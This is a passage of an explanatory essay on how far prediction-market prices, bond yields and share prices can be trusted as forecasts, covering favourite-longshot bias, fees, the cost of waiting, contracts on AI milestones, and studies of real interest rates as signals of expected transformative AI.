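An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Longshots did worst in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most money, so their returns look poor when each contract or each dollar is weighted equally, but good when each event is. The dollar-weighted loss is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%. Under all three weightings, the average longshot price was within a quarter of a percentage point of how often longshots actually won.

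### What a pooled record hides

Prices can be accurate on average and still have large errors that cancel out. Suppose an exchange sells equal numbers of 70-cent contracts on two subjects, and the events happen 83% of the time in one and 57% in the other. The combined rate is 70%, which matches the price, but the price is 13 points too low for the first subject and 13 points too high for the second.

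Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked for such differences in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each subject and each length of time before closing, he fitted the equation:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

Prices are well calibrated if a is 0 and b is 1. If b is above 1, they are too close to 50%, so favourites are too cheap and longshots too expensive. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. Taking a as 0, Le's estimates of b for Kalshi imply these probabilities for a contract that costs 70 cents:

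| Subject | Last hour | Two days to a week before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |

Sport accounts for two-thirds of the Kalshi trades, so a pooled curve mostly describes sport, where short-term prices are accurate. But it would be rash to read every 70-cent political price as an 83% probability. The Kalshi sample contains only about 850 political events, and contracts on the same election tend to be right or wrong together. Le estimates that about half of the variation in b across his data is noise. He also gave more weight to contracts that traded more. Bürgi and colleagues did not, and they found a weaker bias in politics than elsewhere. The direction of the error is more certain than its size, because Le found the same direction on Polymarket.

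Prices can err in opposite directions even within one subject. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Two days before the day's peak, longshots were overpriced by about one percentage point. Six hours before it, contracts costing 75 to 95 cents were overpriced by about ten points, the reverse of the usual bias towards underpriced favourites. Scores for the whole range of temperatures still improved as the peak approached, because the error affected only a few contracts.

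### Who wins, and why the errors last

A small minority of traders makes most of the money. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits. About 69% of traders lost money, according to The Edge Singapore. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) puts the winners at about 40%, which would mean that at most about 60% lost money.

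Successful traders tend to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept existing offers. The split is similar on Kalshi, where Bürgi and colleagues calculated an average return per contract of −9.6% for people who posted offers and −31.5% for those who accepted them. Hanson's argument that bad forecasters lose their money and their influence only partly fits these results, because new losing traders keep arriving.

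Some winning traders may have known the outcome in advance. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that longshots won 52% of the time in military markets, far more often than their prices implied, and treats this as a sign of insider trading. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the profits of the largest winners. Where insiders do trade, a low price before they arrive is a poor guide to the event's probability, but a sudden rise may be good evidence that the event will happen.

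Even fairly sensible traders could produce Kalshi's bias. Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce it by assuming modest disagreement and an average belief 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. Traders would then, on average, put a 5% chance at about 9%. Fees also hurt buyers of longshots more. During the study, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer 7% × p × (1 − p), where p is the contract's price in dollars. The fee was about a third of a cent on either a 5-cent or a 95-cent contract, which is nearly 7% of the price of the longshot but only 0.35% of the price of the favorite. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that fees alone can produce a form of the bias in traders' returns. But fees can't be the whole explanation, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on longshots even in Polymarket contracts without fees.

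Correcting the bias pays too little to attract much money from professional investors. People who posted offers on Kalshi and bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33%. Even in the busiest tenth of markets, trading averaged only $526,245 per contract.

### The cost of waiting

Contracts that take years to resolve also tie up money, which can push their prices below the probability. Suppose cash earns 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest. A contract with a 90% chance of paying $1 in four years is then worth 0.90/1.04⁴, or about 77 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would underestimate the chance by 13 points.

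The buyers of "no" also have to wait to be paid. Their 10% chance of $1 is worth about 8.5 cents today, so they won't trade unless "yes" costs at least 91.5 cents. Any price from 77 to 91.5 cents can persist, even if every trader knows the chance is 90%, because nobody can expect to earn more by correcting it than by holding cash.

The effect is proportionally larger for longshots. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within four years, and "yes" costs 5 cents while "no" costs 95. Buying "no" returns 99/95 − 1, or about 4% on average over the four years, while cash returns 17%, so the price of "yes" can stay five times too high. "Yes" would have to cost more than about 15 cents before buying "no" beat holding cash.

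Lionel Page and Robert Clemen (2013) found this pattern on the now-defunct exchange Intrade, where longshots were overpriced and favourites underpriced far from the closing date, but not near it. In Le's Kalshi data, the average b rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Interest lost while waiting can't explain the bias that Bürgi and colleagues found, since ten days' interest at 4% a year is about 0.1%. Some Polymarket events let traders bet against longshots with less cash, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses on longshots were no smaller in those events. An exchange could remove the cost of waiting by paying interest on the money it holds, so a forecaster reading a long-dated price should check whether it does.

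### Markets against other forecasters

A biased price may still be the best available forecast. Polls measure how people would vote now and aren't meant to predict election day, so Hanson's tally of markets' wins over polls is less impressive than it looks. In 2008 Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien adjusted poll leads for how much leads usually shrink before an election, and the adjusted polls beat the Iowa Electronic Markets, the best-known academic exchange.

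One election can't show whether Kalshi or the polls forecast better. Kalshi's supporters point to 2024, when its prices favoured Donald Trump while most polls suggested a toss-up. But its Trump contracts traded near 62 cents on election evening, and a Trump win is only 1.24 times as likely under a 62% forecast as under a 50% one.

A fairer test came from a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a play-money market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 questions. The market beat the simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the average further from 50%. Moving it helps because each person has only part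 of the evidence, which makes the average too cautious. Judging by Le's figures, political prices may need the same correction.

Critics within effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted prediction markets, use the tournament to argue that these markets are overrated. They concede that real money and more traders might have helped the tournament's market, but many proposed markets would have neither. In an office market on when a colleague will finish a project, for example, traders could earn too little to justify annoying him. Critics also worry about manipulation. In 2012 one trader lost millions on Intrade by betting on Mitt Romney, perhaps to make Romney's campaign look stronger.

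Defenders reply that critics should compare markets with what organisations do now, which is often to ask people who have reasons to slant their answers. Outside experts may also know too little about an organisation to forecast its projects. Hanson argues that manipulation can even improve accuracy, because anyone who pushes a price away from the evidence gives informed traders a chance to profit by pushing it back. That works only if those traders have enough money and notice in time. The critics are right that a skilled team can forecast better than a market, but nobody has hired one for most questions, and a public price is free to use.

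AI systems are another alternative. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues tested a language-model system on questions from five forecasting sites, some of them markets. Its average squared error was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the sites' own crowds. Combining the two gave a slightly better forecast than the crowd alone, which shows that a forecaster who is less accurate than the crowd can still improve the crowd's forecast. Models have improved so much since then that the gap in accuracy may not apply to current ones.

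One of the five sites was Metaculus, which people often quote alongside Kalshi and Polymarket. It collects and combines forecasts but is not a market, so nobody there can profit by buying an underpriced contract. Its forecasts may deserve trust because of their record, but the efficient-market argument does not apply to them.

### Prices on AI milestones

Little of the evidence on accuracy comes from contracts about AI. The whole "Tech" category made up 1.1% of the money in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's sample. Longshots in that category lost 21% with each contract weighted equally (confidence interval −36% to −6%).

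Contracts on which company will lead a ranking in a few weeks come closest to meeting the conditions for deference. They settle soon, the evidence is mostly public, and some attract substantial money. A contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026 had a trading volume of $1.82 million, according to a listing on the data site Struct. On 13 October 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of having October's best model at 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic and under 1% for OpenAI. These prices are better evidence of who will top the contract's chosen measure on one day than of the companies' strength in AI, which is how 吳 (2026) interprets them in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*.

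Kalshi lists contracts on which company's model will have the highest coding average on LiveBench, a public leaderboard, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Later corrections to the leaderboard don't count. In late August, Anthropic's contract cost nearly 60 cents, while a panel of eight experts gave it a median probability of 35%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Anthropic led by two points, but the panel expected new models before the deadline. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a Kalshi contract would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing.

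If the panel was right, a "no" contract was worth 65 cents and cost about 40, so buying it offered an expected gain of more than 60% in four months. Traders with money would want that profit, so the price deserves considerable weight unless the market was too small to interest them. With the log-odds method, giving the price 80% of the weight yields a probability of about 55%, and weighting the price and the panel equally yields 47%.

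Where trading is thin, even the current price is uncertain. Polymarket's undated page *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows $319,365 of trading and a 7% chance that the company will be worth $2 trillion to $2.25 trillion when it goes public. But "yes" costs 11.1 cents and "no" costs 96.8, so someone selling "yes" would get only about 3.2 cents. The 7% is roughly the midpoint between 3.2 and 11.1, and traders have little reason to correct an error within that range. The favourite, $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, has a narrower range relative to its price, from 62.7 to 68.3 cents.

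Vague wording can make a price more misleading than thin trading does. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket put the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst by the end of the year at 6%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) restated this as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds". But AI shares could fall a long way without meeting a contract's definition of a burst bubble, so the 94% isn't the chance of avoiding a large loss. Correcting for the usual overpricing of technology longshots would lower the 6% to about 5%, which matters much less than the definition.

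Contracts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, deserve the least deference. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, an undated listing of a Kalshi contract, shows 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, but the company could build such a system and avoid the term, or use the term for a less capable system. Polymarket's version, which also depends on an announcement and ends on 31 December 2026, had drawn only 504 traders and $78,000 of trading, according to Struct.

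The wait for the payout makes the 2030 price an even less precise guide to probability. If stakes earn no interest for three years while cash earns 4% a year, a price of 44 cents is compatible with any shared belief from about 37% to 49%. Even a perfectly accurate price would only forecast what one company will announce. Someone who wants to know when AI will transform the economy needs a different contract, and no contract can usefully reward people for correctly predicting that AI will kill everyone.

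## What interest rates and share prices say about advanced AI

Payouts on AGI contracts depend on how the contracts are worded, and the contracts attract little money. The US government bond market is one of the busiest in the world and sets interest rates for loans of up to 30 years. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that those rates should reveal whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would greatly speed up economic growth or endanger human survival.

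### The argument from low rates

The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Economists often model it with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over a given period, and g is the expected yearly growth rate over that period. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it. σ measures how much they dislike having little to spend now and a lot later.

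People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, which pushes the interest rate up. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and everyone expects growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If AI were certain to raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. In Chow and colleagues' data, real rates never went above 5%.

The risk of extinction raises rates through ρ. Someone who expects humanity to die out next year gains nothing by saving, so rates should rise whether people expect AI to go well or badly. There is almost no direct evidence of how extinction risk affects rates, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Fear of a disaster that leaves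 survivors could instead lower rates, because people save more when they expect hard times.

At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the US was only 1.6%. Chow and colleagues argued from this that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or the market was badly wrong and anyone who knew it could profit by betting that real rates would rise. They estimated that such an error would leave at least $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone. They considered the efficient-market hypothesis a reasonable starting point, which favours the first possibility, but presented their argument as one model to weigh among several. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also used interest rates to infer that investors did not expect AGI soon.

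The argument depends on real interest rates rising with expected growth, which earlier research had not clearly shown. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) compared the yields of inflation-linked bonds in four countries with later growth, and used professional forecasts of inflation to estimate real rates in 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term rates. In the June 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) report the same pattern across countries for medium-term rates. But no large economy has sustained growth near 30% a year, so the argument extends the relationship far beyond the evidence.

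### How much a low rate rules out

The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain. An investor who is unsure about AI still wants savings in case it never arrives, which holds the rate down. Suppose there is a probability q that within T years humanity will be either extinct or so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. A bond that pays out in T years is then useful only with probability 1 − q, so investors will pay only 1 − q times as much for it. If r₀ is the rate without AI, the new rate r satisfies:

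(1 + r)ᵀ = (1 + r₀)ᵀ / (1 − q)

Starting from a rate of 3%, this gives:

| Chance of transformative AI before the bond pays out | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 5.4% |

The ten-year real rate was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, so investors who reasoned in this way cannot have thought transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving within a decade. The 30-year rate is much less informative, because even a 20% chance adds only 0.8 percentage points to it.

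Nobody knows what the 30-year rate would have been without AI. The Ramsey rule gives 3% for an economy growing at 2%, almost twice the actual rate of 1.6%, so something was holding rates down. Ageing populations and longer retirements are likely causes, since both lead people to save more. If the rate would have been 0.8% without AI, the actual rate would imply a 21% chance of transformative AI.

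### Bets that pay too late

An investor who thinks real rates are too low can sell long-term bonds short. A bond that pays an inflation-adjusted $100 in 30 years costs about $62 when the real rate is 1.6% and about $41 when it is 3%. If the rate rose that much overnight, the short seller would gain about a third of the price at which they sold the bond.

A trader who correctly predicts that AI will cause human extinction won't be alive to spend the winnings, and one who correctly predicts that it will create enormous wealth will collect when money matters least. Informed investors may therefore have little to gain from correcting a wrong price, but the case for deferring to market prices depends on their being able to profit by doing so.

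Defenders of the argument can reply that the trader needn't wait for AI to arrive. Once other investors are convinced, rates will rise, and she can take her profit while it is still useful. This works only if they are convinced early enough. If transformative AI arrives in 2035 and most investors see it coming only in 2034, a trader who bet in 2023 must keep the position open for eleven years to enjoy one year of wealth. Her profit depends on when other investors change their minds, and she may run out of money before they do.

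She could instead borrow and spend the money now. At a real rate of 1.6%, a loan of $100,000 grows to about $161,000 over 30 years, but that debt would matter little to someone who became very rich or died before it was due. However, few people can borrow as cheaply as the US government, and anyone who was wrong about AI would have to repay the debt in old age.

People who expect transformative AI may also be too few to move the market. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as roughly a wealth-weighted average of investors' views. If investors with 1% of the wealth thought the right rate was 31% and everyone else thought it was 3%, the average would be only 3.3%. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest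 rates.

### Fast growth with low rates

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, challenges the theory itself. In his 2026 model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. The extra return investors expect from shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

Rates can fall because AI does not enrich everyone equally. The gains go mainly to people who own shares and other risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may lose wages. As a rough illustration, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of zero if those savers expect their own spending to shrink by 1% a year, ρ is 1% and σ is 1, however fast the economy as a whole is growing.

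Chow and colleagues had considered inequality and thought it would only dampen the effect, because the newly rich would dominate the market and growth of 30% would benefit almost everyone. Maresca's assumptions also matter a great deal. A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presented a model in which each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when AI arrives, and rates rise substantially beforehand. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle even whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates.

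### What yields did when new models came out

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, they measured how bond yields, the returns investors earn by holding bonds until they pay out, changed from several weeks before the release to several weeks after it. They started measuring before the release because some outsiders see a model before the public does.

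Bond yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell in a similar way, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

To find out whether chance could have produced these declines, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with random dates from the same years. In a second test, they kept the real dates but shifted the record of yields forwards or backwards in time. They also split the releases using Metaculus, where the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table shows how often changes this large would occur if the releases had no effect, after correction for testing many bonds at once:

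| Releases and test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All releases, shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Faster-progress releases, random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Faster-progress releases, shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |

Researchers usually want a figure below 5%. The evidence is fairly strong for releases that brought good news about AI progress, but it weakens over the longer period, when more unrelated news can move yields. The other 13 releases showed no significant change. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the periods overlap.

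Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but yields fell around the release of new AI models, whereas Chow and colleagues had predicted a rise. In a simple economic model, the fall implies that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to about 1.5 points, which is most of an ordinary 2% growth rate. Impressive new AI models probably didn't make investors that pessimistic about growth, so Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations.

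Maresca's model is one of them. Another is that AI enriches people who save much of what they gain, and their savings push rates down. A third is that faster growth would make the national debt easier to repay, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion and, if markets fully priced this in, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. But if AI news had made the debt look safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that it did.

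The results also depend on which models are included. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added models that anyone can download, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one, so there was roughly no effect overall. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or the pattern may be due to chance in a small sample.

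### The rise in real yields

Real yields have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues wrote. The 30-year real yield reached 3.02% on 20 August 2026, according to Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026), and was about 2.95% on 24 September. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If growing expectations of transformative AI were the only cause of the rise, the formula above would put the added probability at about 12% within ten years and 34% within 30.

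But the rise has several other possible causes. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, attributes it to traders' growing confidence in economic growth, which need not involve transformative AI. Others blame borrowing to build data centres. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) explains that when AI companies issue more bonds, yields on all bonds have to rise to attract enough buyers, although the effect on government bonds is weaker if investors don't regard the two as close substitutes. That borrowing could raise rates even if no bond investor expected AI to transform the economy.

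The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits for pushing up long-term yields. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), he bases this on data showing who in the American economy is saving and who is borrowing. He tested the idea again when AI shares fell after the November midterm elections, as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he reasoned that if AI had been pushing long-term yields up, they should now have fallen. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but the implied yield on a ten-year loan starting ten years later did not.

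One week is weak evidence, especially because a strong jobs report came out on its last trading day. Tighter rules might also slow the building of data centres without changing anyone's view of AI in the 2040s. Three weeks earlier, long-term yields had fallen by about 0.1 percentage points in a day despite bad news about inflation. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributed the fall to worries about AI.

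A longer study supports neither explanation. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tracked four estimates of the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. All four rose by about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to 2025. They then added up the changes that occurred within a day of major news. News about government finances accounted for about 20% of the rise. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI releases. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise "a puzzle". But their data end in September 2025, and investors may learn about AI gradually instead of on release days.

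### Deferring to bonds since 2023

Someone who deferred to bond prices at the start of 2023 would have concluded that transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years and fairly unlikely within 30. Neither period is over, and growth is far below 30%, so events have not refuted either conclusion. By autumn 2023, forecasters on Metaculus consistently put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%, but human-level AI might not transform the economy.

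A trader who bet against bonds by shorting a 30-year inflation-linked bond at the end of 2022 would have gained roughly a quarter of its original price by August 2026, before interest and costs. The 2022 price was a poor forecast of the 2026 price, but this does not show that investors were wrong about AI, since deficits may have caused much of the rise in interest rates.

Consistent deference would also have led to odd conclusions. A person who treated every fall in yields as evidence against transformative AI would have become more sceptical around the same releases that moved Metaculus forecasts to earlier dates. Even today's ten-year real yield of about 2.9% is far below the 10.4% that the simple formula gives for a 50% chance of transformative AI within a decade. This gap is a reason to doubt that most investors expect transformative AI so soon, provided they would save less in anticipation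 of it. If Maresca is right that AI could lower rates, the low yield is not evidence against such expectations.

### Why AI shares cannot settle it

AI companies' share prices are an unreliable sign of whether investors expect transformative AI, because only the prospect of a good outcome could raise them. Nobody would collect dividends after extinction, so investors who expected both faster growth and a greater risk of extinction might pay more for shares, less, or the same.

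Faster growth doesn't necessarily raise share prices either, because it also raises the return that investors require. Take the share from the earlier example, which pays $4 next year and is worth $100 when dividends grow at 2% and investors require 6%. Suppose AI adds three percentage points to growth throughout the economy, including this company's dividends. By the Ramsey rule, the required return rises by σ times three points:

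| σ | Dividend growth | Required return | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 7.5% | $160 |
| 1 | 5% | 9% | $100 |
| 2 | 5% | 12% | $57 |

An AI company's profits might grow much faster than the economy, which would raise its share price. But the share price could be just as high if the company made large but ordinary profits without AI transforming the economy, or if the stock were in a bubble.

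Some investors may buy AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper that AI agents largely wrote from Andrew Chen's outline, models a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy 50% larger but cuts ordinary investors' spending by 25%. AI shares do well in that event, so investors pay extra for them as insurance. With a 1% chance of such a leap in each period, AI shares in the model cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do. A high price could therefore reflect a small chance of personal disaster rather than confidence that AI will soon make everyone rich.

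Share prices barely reacted to the model releases that moved bonds. Andrews and Farboodi applied the same method to the S&P 500 and to Nvidia, whose chips several leading AI companies use, and found no lasting unusual movement in either. This held whether forecasters took the new model as a sign of faster or slower progress.
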